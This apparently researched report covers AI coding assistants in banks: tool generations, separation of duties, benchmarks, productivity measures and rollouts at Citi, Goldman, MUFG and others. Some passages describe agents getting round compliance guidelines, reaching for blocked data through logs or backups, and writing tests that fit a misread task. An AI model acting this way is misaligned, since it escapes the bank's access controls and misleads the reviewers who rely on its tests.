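# AI coding assistants in banks and other large firms: adoption, oversight and effects on productivity

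## What is an AI coding assistant, and how does code reach production in a bank?

An AI coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model to suggest, write, change or explain code for a software developer. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Banks depend on software to move payments, price loans and keep track of customers' balances, and many have given their developers these assistants. How much an assistant helps depends on more than how fast it produces code, because several people handle a change to a bank's software before it affects a customer's account, and speeding up one step can leave the others as slow as before.

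### Three generations of tool

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. It sorts AI coding tools into three generations.

AI coding assistants began as autocomplete. GitHub launched its Copilot assistant in June 2022, and it originally suggested the next few lines of code at the cursor as the developer typed. The developer could accept the suggestion, edit it or keep typing. Firms track these choices as an acceptance rate, though that measure has problems. Each suggestion is short enough to read, but there are so many that developers start to skim them. The errors they miss tend to be small and plausible, such as "at least" where the rule was "more than", or an amount rounded the wrong way. Chat windows inside the code editor followed in 2023, and developers used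 them to ask questions and copy over the answers.

Coding agents that work beside the developer began to spread in early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent then searches the existing code, edits several files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, approves or rejects the proposed changes, and remains responsible for the result. The developer mostly sees a list of changed lines, which is a weakness because the list doesn't show files that the agent should have changed but didn't.

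The third generation works unattended. GitHub introduced such an agent on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it a task as they would to a colleague, and the agent, running on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, tests it and sends back a finished proposal. The developer sees the result but not the false starts, and decides whether to accept it, ask for revisions or reject it. If the agent misread the task, it may also have written tests that match the misreading, and those tests will pass.

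The line between the last two generations is blurry, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can fit either generation, depending on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely they supervise the work.

### From ticket to release

Suppose a bank decides to charge 2 euros on instant transfers above 1,000 euros, and to exempt customers under 18. Someone writes a ticket, which describes the change and gives its start date and the name of whoever asked for it. A developer picks up the ticket, finds the code that calculates fees, and edits it on a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes don't affect anyone else. The developer saves the work as one or more commits. Each commit is a set of related changes with a short description, and a developer can reverse it later.

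Next the developer opens a pull request, a packaged set of changes for colleagues to review. A reviewer might ask why a transfer of exactly 1,000 euros incurs the fee. Automatic tests also run. One sends 1,500 euros from an adult's account and checks for a 2 euro charge, and another sends the same amount from a 17-year-old's account and checks that there is no charge. Once the reviewer is satisfied and the tests pass, someone merges the pull request into the main code. In a bank, the rule then needs formal approval before it is released into production, meaning the systems that handle real customers' money.

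The table below adds the ticket, test, review and approval steps to Demirer and colleagues' scheme, which shows where each kind of tool enters the process.

| Step | Autocomplete | Agent beside the developer | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | no part | developer turns it into a prompt | receives it as its task |
| Edit | suggests lines | edits files while the developer watches | edits files alone |
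| Tests before review | no part | runs them, retries | runs them, retries |
| Commit | no part | helps describe the change | creates it |
| Pull request | no part | helps describe the change | opens a draft |
| Review | no part | can summarise the change | revises on request |
| Approval | no part | no part | no part |
| Release | no part | no part | no part |

Each generation reaches further down the path than the one before, and none of them reaches the end of it.

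### What a bank adds

Small software companies often let a developer merge a change and release it the same afternoon. Banks usually don't, partly by choice and partly because their regulators expect them not to.

Separation of duties is the rule that the person who writes a change may not approve and release it alone. It protects against fraud as well as error, because a developer who could release code without review could also exempt their own account from the fee. Unattended agents make the rule harder to apply. If a developer assigns the fee ticket to an agent and then approves the agent's pull request, two names appear on the record but only one person has looked at the code. The bank has to decide whether assigning the task counts as writing the change. If it doesn't, a developer can get a change released without a second person reading it, which is much of what the rule is meant to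 prevent.

Change management is the formal process for approving, testing, recording and reversing changes to live systems. For the fee rule, it would mean a risk rating, a release date that avoids the end-of-month payment peak, and a written plan for switching the fee off if it goes wrong. These steps take days or weeks, no matter how quickly someone wrote the code.

The bank also keeps audit records, so that an examiner can trace a wrong charge back to the line of code, its author and its approver. Unattended agents leave their own account name or a standard label on their work, so Demirer and colleagues could identify their users from public records. For autocomplete, they needed Microsoft's confidential subscription data, because a commit written with autocomplete looks like any other commit by that developer. A bank that wants to know later which of those lines came from a model therefore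 has to record it when the code is written.

AI coding assistants can also expose confidential data, because they send code and surrounding material to a language model, often on another company's servers. Payment code may be stored near passwords, fraud thresholds or test files containing real account numbers, and an agent that searches for context can send these too, even if nobody meant to share them.

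Some banks also still run central systems in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. A fee, for example, may depend on an overnight program whose authors retired long ago and whose rules nobody wrote down anywhere else. Less COBOL is publicly available than code in newer languages, so models have had less to learn from, and few reviewers read it fluently. The quality of an assistant's suggestions can vary even among common languages. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon, one of whom complained that Copilot "does not work as well for C#".

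### What coding agents could do by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, agents were finishing a good share of substantial tasks alone, and the share was rising quickly. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users, which is closer to what a bank's developers do.

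Code can also complete a task without being good enough for a colleague to accept. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 experienced open-source developers built test tasks from projects they maintain and set criteria for whether they would merge the result. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. The best model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has no obvious reason to make agents look bad. The benchmark also tests for agents that fix a bug in one place but leave the same bug in a related piece of code. In the fee example, the mobile app would charge correctly but the overnight run of standing orders would not.

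Those projects are open source. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) is closer to a bank's situation because its tasks come from companies' private code and include billing and tax calculations. The top model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of the tasks. The set has only ten tasks, so one unusually hard task could move that score by several points, and the result is best read as "well under half".

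Results are similar for research work outside software. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A bank therefore still needs a person to read what the agent produced.

### What researchers count

Benchmarks test an agent alone. To find out whether a firm gets more done, researchers have to choose something to count, and the usual measures can give very different results for the same work.

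Lines of code are the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to inflate. A developer who knows the payments system might add the fee in 40 lines by reusing an existing function, while an agent that missed the function might write 400. The number of commits depends less on the length of the code, but it varies with habit, since one developer might save the fee rule as a single commit and another as six. Merged pull requests are closer to a measure of finished work because somebody has reviewed and accepted them. But people who split their work into small pieces get higher counts, as Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) acknowledge about their own study of Microsoft engineers, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They add that the count can miss declines in quality, such as needlessly complicated code.

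Task time is how long a developer needs to finish a defined piece of work. The measure is easy to interpret, but it normally excludes review, approval and release. If the fee rule takes ten working days from ticket to release, and writing the code takes two of them, an assistant that doubles coding speed saves one of the ten days.

Of these measures, releases come closest to what a customer would notice. But they are rare, and one may contain a single fix while the next contains fifty. In a bank with a fixed monthly release date, the number of releases cannot rise even if each release contains more changes.

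The measured effect of coding agents depends heavily on what is counted. Among developers who took up agents that work beside them in 2025, Demirer and colleagues estimate that lines changed rose by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. In one group of open-source projects in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), lines added also rose more than commits after an agent was adopted, by 77% compared with 36%.

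Demirer and colleagues calculate these percentages by averaging each developer's own percentage change, so a person who hardly codes counts as much as one who codes all day. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises 12%, from 102 commits to 114. A bank that wants to know how much more software it will get needs a measure closer to the second. The study also leaves out internal company software, which is most of what a bank writes.

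Surveying developers is easier than measuring their output, but the results depend on what the survey asks. At BNY Mellon, Chen and colleagues found that 86% of those who answered were satisfied with Copilot, while around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied with Copilot but estimated that it saved them half an hour a week at most.

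### How researchers make the comparison

Comparing output before and after a tool arrives is badly misleading, because a project may adopt a coding agent when, and because, work on it is about to increase. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that commits rose from 151 to 752 in four open-source projects that adopted an agent, but the figure is in an appendix that cautions against reading its descriptive tables as effect sizes. The methods below estimate, in different ways, what would have happened without the tool.

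A randomised trial assigns people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance, so that apart from the AI, the groups differ only by luck. If 100 developers with the tool finish 12 tasks each and 100 without it finish 10, the tool is the likely reason for the 20% gap. The same design can compare two tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer model, and those with the newer one took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result.

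Difference-in-differences estimates a tool's effect by taking the change in a group that got the tool and subtracting the change over the same period in a group that did not. If one team goes from 10 pull requests a month to 14 while a similar team without the tool goes from 10 to 12, the estimate is 2 extra pull requests a month, not 4. The estimate is valid only if both teams' output would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

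*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses this design to compare open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that never did. It is now hard to find people who don't use AI, so Demirer and colleagues compare each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier. To check whether developers pick up new tools when they are busy, they also ran the same analysis on Docker, a packaging tool without AI. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, so some of the 109% rise for agents may reflect busy spells, though probably not most of it.

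A synthetic control is an estimate of what users would have done without the tool, built from the records of non-users. If the estimate is 50 merged pull requests a week and the group merges 62, the estimated gain is 24%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found the same estimated gain for Microsoft engineers who used command-line agents in the second week of January 2026. As a check, they repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025, when there should have been no effect, and got a change of about minus 1%. The method still can't rule out that the early users happened to be working on something that was about to ship.

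Comparing the same engineer's weeks with and without the tool avoids the question of whether users and non-users are alike. If an engineer merges 4 pull requests in weeks without the tool and 5 in weeks with it, skill, seniority and team cannot explain the 25% difference, but differences between the weeks can. At Microsoft, engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks with five or more days of agent use than in weeks with none. However, an engineer who is on leave from Wednesday will have both fewer days of use and fewer merged pull requests that week. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association, not proof of cause, which seems right.

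Chance affects the estimates from all of these methods, and a confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. An estimated 10% gain is strong evidence of a real gain if the 95% interval runs from 8% to 12%, but if it runs from minus 5% to 25%, the true effect could be a slowdown. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect.

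The 24% gain at Microsoft has a credible interval (similar to a confidence interval) of 14.5% to 33.7%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Intervals matter just as much when two estimates seem to differ. The Microsoft gain was 29% in February and 20% across March and April, with ranges of roughly 18% to 44% and 7% to 36%. These ranges are consistent with the gain having lasted, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude, but also with it having fallen by half.

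## How have banks rolled the tools out?

The large banks that have described their rollouts mostly followed the same order. Lawyers and security staff assessed a product, a limited group of engineers tried it, the bank bought licences for most of its developers, and about a year later it added coding agents. Banks differ much more over who may use the tools and on what terms, and they were still changing these rules in late 2026. In October, Goldman Sachs took coding agents away from its traders and bankers, three months after its chief information officer had praised what staff outside technology were building with AI.

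### From assessment to agents

During the assessment, lawyers read the supplier's contract to find out who owns the code, whether the supplier may keep it or train models on it, and in which countries staff may use the product. Security staff check what data the tool can read and where it sends that data. A pilot then tests whether the tool helps developers.

The Australian bank ANZ was piloting GitHub Copilot with 1,000 engineers when iTnews published *ANZ targets 3000 engineers to use GitHub Copilot*, apparently around late 2023. Its chief technology officer, Tim Hogarth, hoped to have around 3,000 using it by the end of the financial year. His team set its criteria for success in advance and then timed engineers on invented programming problems, so the case for more licences rested on measurements rather than impressions. ANZ kept the tool away from confidential data. Because its engineers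 work in many countries, it also had to check local rules as it expanded.

In June 2024, Goldman Sachs announced that more than 9,000 developers, about 80% of its engineers, would have Copilot by the end of the month. *Goldman Sachs CIO says AI tools may offer superhuman productivity* (Sharon Goldman, 2024) described it as the first generative AI tool that the bank offered across the firm. Code was a sensible place to start because banks already test and review it before use. Marco Argenti, the chief information officer, said that Copilot's output would go through the same quality checks as everything else. Summaries of legal documents had no such checks. Argenti expected document work to be harder and wouldn't say when the tool for it would be ready.

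Citi's rollout was larger still. It began giving Copilot to its 40,000 developers around mid-2024 and added Devin, Cognition's agent, about a year later, according to American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers*, an undated article that seems to be from July 2025. In a typical task, a developer tells Devin to upgrade a software library (ready-made code that other programs rely on), then accepts or rejects the result. Citi also used Devin to apply suppliers' patches, write documentation and translate programs from one programming language to another.

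David Griffiths, then Citi's chief technology officer, advised against asking an agent to build a complicated feature from start to finish. That advice is less relevant now that agents can finish much longer tasks. Citi's other limit, that agents may not release code themselves, still applies because it depends on who should be accountable for a change, which better models don't determine.

Goldman has taken longer to move from licences to agents than it took to get the licences. American Banker's article on Citi mentions that Goldman was testing Devin for an expected rollout to its 12,000 developers. In 2026, American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* still described the work as a pilot. One reason may be that agents change the job more than autocomplete does. Argenti said developers used to write code to a specification, but now they choose the outcome,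 write the specification themselves and review the agent's work. He thinks helping people through this change is probably the most critical part of the effort.

The two executives disagree about what an agent is. Argenti compares agents to very smart junior colleagues, and came to value one that told him "no", because it is hard to delegate to a colleague who accepts everything. Griffiths is wary of such comparisons. He said agents are "technology systems" that need their own identities, access rights and automated tests, and that he doesn't want creativity from an agent when it patches software. Griffiths's view is the safer starting point for a bank, because a manager can't rely on an agent, as they could on a junior colleague, to explain a week later why it opened a file. The bank therefore has to restrict and record the agent's access from the start.

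Bank of America has been more cautious. *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) reports that the bank has expanded its use of AI for writing code, but that its technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, has been conservative about agents that act on their own. He feels vindicated by a growing number of incidents with rogue agents.

Old code is a separate obstacle. MUFG Bank belongs to Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, Japan's largest financial group, and its core banking system has kept the same architecture since 1987. The in-house part alone has about 150 million lines, according to DeveloperZine's *1億5,000万ステップの勘定系をどう変えるか？*, a report on a 2026 talk by the bank's technology subsidiary. The subsidiary had agents write code in PL/I, a mainframe language from the 1960s, and ran into a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At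 roughly ten tokens a line, the in-house code is 1.5 billion tokens long. A model that could read a million tokens at once would see less than a thousandth of that code, so it could miss a rule that affects a fee.

The bank has kept to its plans. In July 2026 it and the subsidiary formed a partnership with the software companies Red Hat and IBM Japan to apply AI-driven development across its financial systems, according to クラウド Watch's *三菱UFJ銀行、レッドハット、日本IBMなど4社、AI駆動型開発の金融システムへの適用に向けた戦略的パートナーシップを締結* (2026). The announcement describes the planned scope of the work, and it will be some time before anyone can judge the results.

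### Who may use an agent?

*Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (PYMNTS, November 3, 2026) compared the rules at four banks. Goldman restricts coding agents by job. BNY lets staff build with AI, but on a platform the bank governs. MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. Deutsche Bank gives assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds the developers responsible for the code they commit. These rules address different concerns, and a bank could adopt all of them together.

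Goldman's rule covers Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools. Bloomberg had reported it a day earlier, citing internal guidance that the bank updated in October. Engineers kept the tools, and so did the "strats", quantitative specialists who work between trading, research and software engineering. Heaton (2026) writes in *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* that traders and bankers had been using the tools to monitor clients' trading flows and model positions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, adds that traders and bankers also used them to make text and graphics, that the bank had no internal replacement ready, and that some staff were annoyed.

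The decision reversed a policy the bank had been proud of. In July, Argenti had praised "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and use what the AI writes without necessarily reading the code. Goldman's non-technical staff built tools this way and handed them to the engineers to improve.

Goldman has said little about why it stopped. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bank weighs factors "including productivity and risk management" before it decides who keeps a tool for the long term, and Heaton points out that the bank has not linked the decision to any incident. The risk concern is probably that traders' tools go unchecked. A trader can build a monitor for client flows without a ticket, a reviewer or tests, yet the whole desk may come to rely on it. If the monitor silently drops one client's trades, the desk may not notice until a position is wrong. The productivity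 concern is less clear. Engineers may have spent longer repairing the prototypes than the prototypes saved, but Goldman hasn't said so.

Another argument for limits, from Heaton, is that people who have never used a developer's tools don't know which files those tools create or publish. Heaton cites 1,122 public Claude Code files that leaked passwords, which support the general worry but aren't evidence about Goldman. Cornelißen thinks the real problem lies in rules and training, and that taking the tools away doesn't solve it. Cornelißen has a point, because traders still need quick tools and a banker without an agent can still build a fragile spreadsheet. But training a banker to review code takes far longer than training one to prompt an agent, and Goldman already employs 12,000 people who can review code.

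The traders and bankers have lost the tools that write, run and fix programs, but they can still use the bank's general AI assistant. Argenti opened it to the whole firm in 2025, and it handles an average of more than a million prompts a month.

BNY's rule restricts where people can build, rather than who can. PYMNTS counts more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on Eliza, the bank's in-house platform. Such a platform lets the bank decide once which data the tools on it may read, keep a record of what they do, and switch one off if it goes wrong. An agent on a trader's own computer leaves most of that to the trader. The count of 400 is a poor guide to how much coding is done with AI, though, because a "solution" could as easily be a chatbot that searches the staff handbook as a program that somebody would otherwise have written by hand. BNY's professional developers also have Copilot, the tool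 that Chen and colleagues asked them about. So the difference between the two banks may be smaller than the headline suggests. Both let ordinary staff use AI inside a system that the bank controls, and the tool Goldman withdrew was of a more powerful kind.

At Deutsche Bank, every commit carries a developer's name, and that developer answers for any errors in the code, whichever tool wrote it. The rule gives developers a strong reason to read the code but no extra time to do so. An agent can produce 400 lines in two minutes, but reading them takes as long as it ever did, and deadlines may not allow for that. Citi has much the same rule, with a human developer in charge of every task that Devin does, so personal responsibility is better seen as a minimum that banks share than as a policy distinctive to one bank.

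### What the bank builds and what the agent can reach

Banks that say they built their own AI tool have rarely built the model. Argenti said in October 2023 that he saw no need for Goldman to train a large model from scratch, though he added that he "might be completely wrong". The bank planned to connect models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta to its own platform. A bank can also build its own harness, the software that lets a model search and edit files and run commands. Claude Code is a harness, and a bank can replace it with its own while still renting the model.

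MUFG designed its own version of Claude Code because the original was too effective at obtaining information and bypassing the bank's security and compliance guidelines, according to WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code*. This explanation comes from Stu Taylor, who leads AI for the bank's global markets business everywhere except Japan. In the Japanese version of the report, *MUFG、コンプライアンス対応の「Claude Code」を開発*, Taylor calls Claude Code phenomenal but says public harnesses, including Cursor and GitHub's Copilot Workspace, are difficult to control. He also says a human already oversees every AI tool at the bank.

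An agent could get round a guideline without anyone intending it. Agents often work with the access rights of the person who started them. A developer may be able to open a folder of client trades but know that it is off limits for testing. An agent that needs realistic test data may open the folder anyway, and if something blocks it, look for the same data in a log or a backup. Software that the bank controls can refuse the agent's command, which a written guideline can't do.

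Citi is more confident about its agents. The bank gives Devin a knowledge base of its documentation and best practices, and Griffiths said that the agents therefore "always do it in a way that is compliant". Written guidance surely makes compliant code more likely, but MUFG's experience is a good reason to doubt the "always". Griffiths also said that an agent gives a consistent result every time. Language models can answer the same request differently at different times, so any consistency Citi gets probably depends a good deal on its tests and reviews.

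Citi also has a firmer control, which limits its agents to the bank's internal code and stops them from fetching code from the web. The agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, and Citi restricts what that search can reach. ANZ's ban on confidential data guards against secrets leaving the bank, while Citi's rule guards against bringing in code that might have security flaws or a licence the bank can't accept. A bank has reason to want both protections. The drawback of Citi's rule is that its agents can't look up a recently published fix on the web.

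By December 2, 2026, MUFG Bank had also set up an environment for its developers to use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that gives companies access to AI models, according to *MUFG deepens AWS AI push across banking operations* (Lagonsin, 2026). The in-house tool and the Bedrock environment may serve different staff, since Taylor's job covers global markets outside Japan. They also address different problems. Bedrock gives the bank an approved route for sending code to a model, whereas the harness determines which files the agent opens. An agent could therefore read the wrong folder even if every prompt went through an approved cloud.

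Differences between countries also complicate rollouts. MUFG Bank is building a cloud environment that spans the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It has finished the American part and is working elsewhere on identity checks and security limits that reflect local law. In April 2026, Goldman's bankers in Hong Kong lost access to Claude on the bank's internal platform. According to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*, the bank had consulted Anthropic, read its contract strictly and concluded that staff there should not use any Anthropic product. Hong Kong was not on Anthropic's list of supported markets, Private Banker International noted, and Gemini and ChatGPT stayed available. Because Goldman had connected several suppliers to one platform, it could drop one in Hong Kong and still offer staff there the others. That would be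 harder for banks that rely on a single supplier's agent. Legal assessment evidently has to continue after a bank issues licences.

### What gains have banks announced?

Bank executives have given figures for what the tools save. ANZ explained how it calculated its figure, but Citi and Goldman gave no method for theirs. PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank Points to Proven Returns on AI Investments* (2026) reports the most dramatic claim, which Denis Roux, a Deutsche Bank executive, made in June 2026.

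| Bank and date | Speaker | Tool | Announced gain | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANZ, about late 2023 | Tim Hogarth | Copilot | some work up to 50% faster | timed exercises with and without the tool | iTnews |
| Citi, about July 2025 | David Griffiths | Copilot | 5% to 15% more productive | estimate for regular users, no method given | American Banker |
| Citi, about July 2025 | David Griffiths | Devin | 2 to 20 times as fast | estimate for certain tasks, no method given | American Banker |
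| Citi, about July 2025 | the bank | Citi Squad, an in-house tool | about 100,000 hours a week | 740,000 automated reviews, no method given for the hours | American Banker |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Marco Argenti | AI coding tools, including the Devin pilot | up to 20% more efficient | no method given | American Banker |
| Deutsche Bank, June 2026 | Denis Roux | AI in general | two years down to three months | completion time of some tasks | PYMNTS |

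Griffiths's two estimates could both be true, even though they look far apart. Suppose that library upgrades and similar chores take up four hours of a developer's 40-hour week. An agent that does them twice as fast saves two hours, or 5% of the week, and one that does them 20 times as fast saves 3.8 hours, or 9.5%. Even an infinitely fast agent couldn't save more than the four hours. A bank can therefore tell very little about its overall gain from the speedup on a single task unless it also knows how much of the week the task used to take. The Copilot estimate covers developers who use the tool regularly, and people tend to keep using a tool that suits their work, so the average gain across all 40,000 is probably lower.

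Citi's figure of 100,000 hours saved a week comes to two and a half hours for each developer, but it is hard to reconcile with the number of reviews. If the tool had done all 740,000 reviews in the first half of 2025, that would be about 28,000 a week, and each would have to save three and a half hours, which is a long time to spend reviewing one change. Spreading the reviews over a longer period makes the saving per review even larger. Either the weekly number of reviews had climbed far above its average by July, or the estimate includes more than reviewers' time, such as time developers spent waiting or would have spent on bugs that the tool caught early.

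The "up to 20%" efficiency gain at Goldman is a maximum, so the figure would be accurate even if one team had gained 20% and every other team 5%. "Efficiency" could mean time saved, code produced or projects finished, and the Demirer study found that such measures can differ many times over for the same developers.

Roux's example differs because it concerns how long a piece of work took from start to finish. Cutting two years to three months saves 21 of 24 months, which faster coding alone can't do where coding is a small part of the job, as it was for the fee rule. At Deutsche Bank, either coding filled nearly all of the original two years, as it might when converting a large old system, or the bank changed more than its tools. The figure also covers only "some" tasks, and executives usually choose their better results for public talks.

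ANZ's number has the best support of the six, but it comes from exercises the bank invented, done with an autocomplete tool from three years ago. Real work at a bank also includes finding out what existing code does and waiting for other people.

The newest figures, from late 2026, are mostly about work other than coding. Lagonsin reports that MUFG forecasts a 90% cut in certain staff tasks in its overseas operations from an agent system that extracts business processes from thousands of pages of documents. Kell reports that Bank of America saves nearly a minute per customer call. Neither figure supports a business case for coding agents, because neither measures coding work.

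Executives at Citi and Goldman have said that they want more software from their current developers and that the tools were not replacing any of them. If the banks keep to that, the gains will shorten the backlog but won't lower the wage bill. Meanwhile, the cost of the tools can rise with every task. According to Free Press Journal's *Deutsche Bank Uses AI To Cut Project Timelines From Years To Months*, Deutsche Bank is wary of usage-based pricing and is tracking what it gets for the money, even though it reports some of the largest savings of any bank.

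## Which developers take the tools up, and what does their use cost?

When a bank gives its developers an assistant, as Citi did for 40,000 of them, it may not know how many will use it. The most detailed evidence on who does comes from Microsoft, a software company, not a bank. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied which Microsoft engineers took up Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, where developers type instructions instead of clicking. An engineer's colleagues mattered much more than seniority or years at the company. Since then, many firms have become more worried about what the tools cost to use than about low use, because suppliers usually charge for every piece of text an agent processes.

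### Trying an agent and keeping it

The study began with everyone at Microsoft who had a software engineer's job title. It left out two large divisions with wide access to Claude Code, and anyone elsewhere who held or had lost a Claude Code licence, because those people were choosing between two agents. It also left out engineers who had used Copilot CLI before January 5, 2026. Everyone who remained could have tried Copilot CLI, and Microsoft's telemetry recorded which of them did so up to April 29.

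First use meant opening the agent once. Continued use meant being active on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with that first use, or about half the working days. This separates people who were curious from those who found a use for the agent. Two weeks is a short period, though, so an engineer who used the agent heavily for that long and then dropped it still counts as a continued user.

For each week, the researchers looked at the engineers who had not yet tried the agent. They used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the odds of trying it that week varied with colleagues' use over the previous 14 days, earlier use of Copilot in the code editor, pull requests, career stage and years at the company. The model compared people within the same week and the same broad division, so a company-wide event or one enthusiastic division can't explain the results.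 A second model used the same factors to predict who kept using the agent.

| Engineer's situation | Compared with | Odds of first use | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same second-level manager used the agent | none did | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | manager did not | +82% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of code-review partners used it | none did | +54% | similar rise |
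| Used Copilot in the editor on more than 60 days in the previous 13 weeks | no use | +83% | 12% to 15% lower |
| Created two or more pull requests a week | none | +34% | +31% |
| In first year at Microsoft | 5 to 15 years | +11% | no clear difference |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 216% rise in odds means a smaller percentage rise in probability. Suppose that 2% of engineers whose colleagues don't use the agent try it in a given week. Their odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Multiplying by 3.16 gives 0.064, which is a probability of about 6%, roughly triple the starting figure. But if the starting probability were 50%, the odds would go from 1 to 3.16 and the probability to 76%, about 1.5 times as high. Over 16 weeks, a steady 2% a week would lead 28% of engineers to try the agent, and 6% a week would lead 63% to try it.

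Earlier Copilot users were more likely than other engineers to try the agent but less likely to keep it, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to go back to. This complicates matters for a bank that hopes to pick its pilot group from its keenest autocomplete users. The difference in how many kept the agent is small, however. If 40% of other engineers kept it, odds 15% lower would mean that 36% of the earlier Copilot users did.

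Senior engineers were somewhat more likely to try the agent than mid-level ones, and junior engineers somewhat less. One principal-level developer said in a survey that each round with the agent took 10 to 15 minutes, which was fine because there were designs to review and meetings to attend in the meantime. Junior developers may have less other work to do while they wait. The survey went to people who had attended an internal event about agents, so it is better evidence of why people like agents than of why they don't.

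### Do developers copy one another?

Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that adoption is largely social, and advise firms to make engineers' use of agents visible to their peers. They acknowledge two other explanations. Similar people cluster together, so a group of engineers whose work suits a command-line agent might all take it up without influencing one another. And when managers use the tool, their teams may take that as an instruction to use it too, or may have been told to.

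The figures give some support to the explanation about managers. The figure for people who merely share a second-level manager is four times as large as the figure for people who review each other's code. If developers mainly learned by watching colleagues, review partners should have the strongest influence, because they see each other's work up close. A senior manager who organises training or sets a target would produce the pattern found here. The influence of the hierarchy also looks weaker for continued use than for first use, while the influence of review partners does not. Perhaps managers get people to try the tool, and close colleagues help them find uses for it.

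This comparison is only suggestive. Review partners often share a second-level manager, so the two effects are hard to separate. The review measure is also more sensitive to one person's behaviour. An engineer with three review partners passes the 25% mark as soon as one of them opens the agent, whereas in a group of 60 it takes more than 15 people. A bank could test this better by randomly choosing which teams see a demonstration first, then checking whether neighbouring teams start using the agent without one.

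### Uptake elsewhere

Uptake can rise quickly and then fall back. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 engineers at 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy. The share using an in-house assistant rose from 4% in the first month to a peak of 83% in the sixth, then settled at about 60%. If 1mg had bought a licence for each engineer using the assistant in the peak month, more than a quarter of the licences would later have gone unused.

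Difficulty with the tools doesn't seem to hold most people back, although the evidence is thin. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 57 people at a technology company, 86% of whom said it had been easy to adapt. But people who gave up on an assistant are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The survey is more useful on motives. Researchers wanted almost nothing except productivity, while consultants also wanted help understanding code, so one training course may not suit both.

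At Uber, 95% of engineers used tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, but agents generated only around 10% of the company's code, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*.

### From targets to caps

Several firms pushed their developers to use the tools. JPMorgan asked its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists to make AI part of their regular work, according to a Business Insider report cited in AI News' *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (2026). The bank's systems labelled people "light" or "heavy" users, and the label could influence performance reviews. Uber told staff to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked them on their use, according to The American Bazaar. Amazon had a leaderboard of token use, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course,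 Cut AI Spending* (2026).

Setting a target for token use rewards waste. A developer who gets the right change from one clear request will rank below one who lets an agent work aimlessly all afternoon. At Meta, staff competing for titles such as "Token Legend" had agents do research for hours just to increase their token counts, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Employees there used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost over $1.4 million at a list price of $5 per million.

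By June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting use and Amazon had dropped its leaderboard (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). JPMorgan changed direction almost as fast. In July, less than four months after the reports of its tracking, its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told investors that staff should use "the right model for the right purpose", because summarising an analyst's report doesn't require the most expensive one (PYMNTS, 2026, *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage*). In September the bank capped Claude Code at $2,000 a month for certain engineers, who can ask for more (Blake, 2026, *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan*).

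### Why the bills grew

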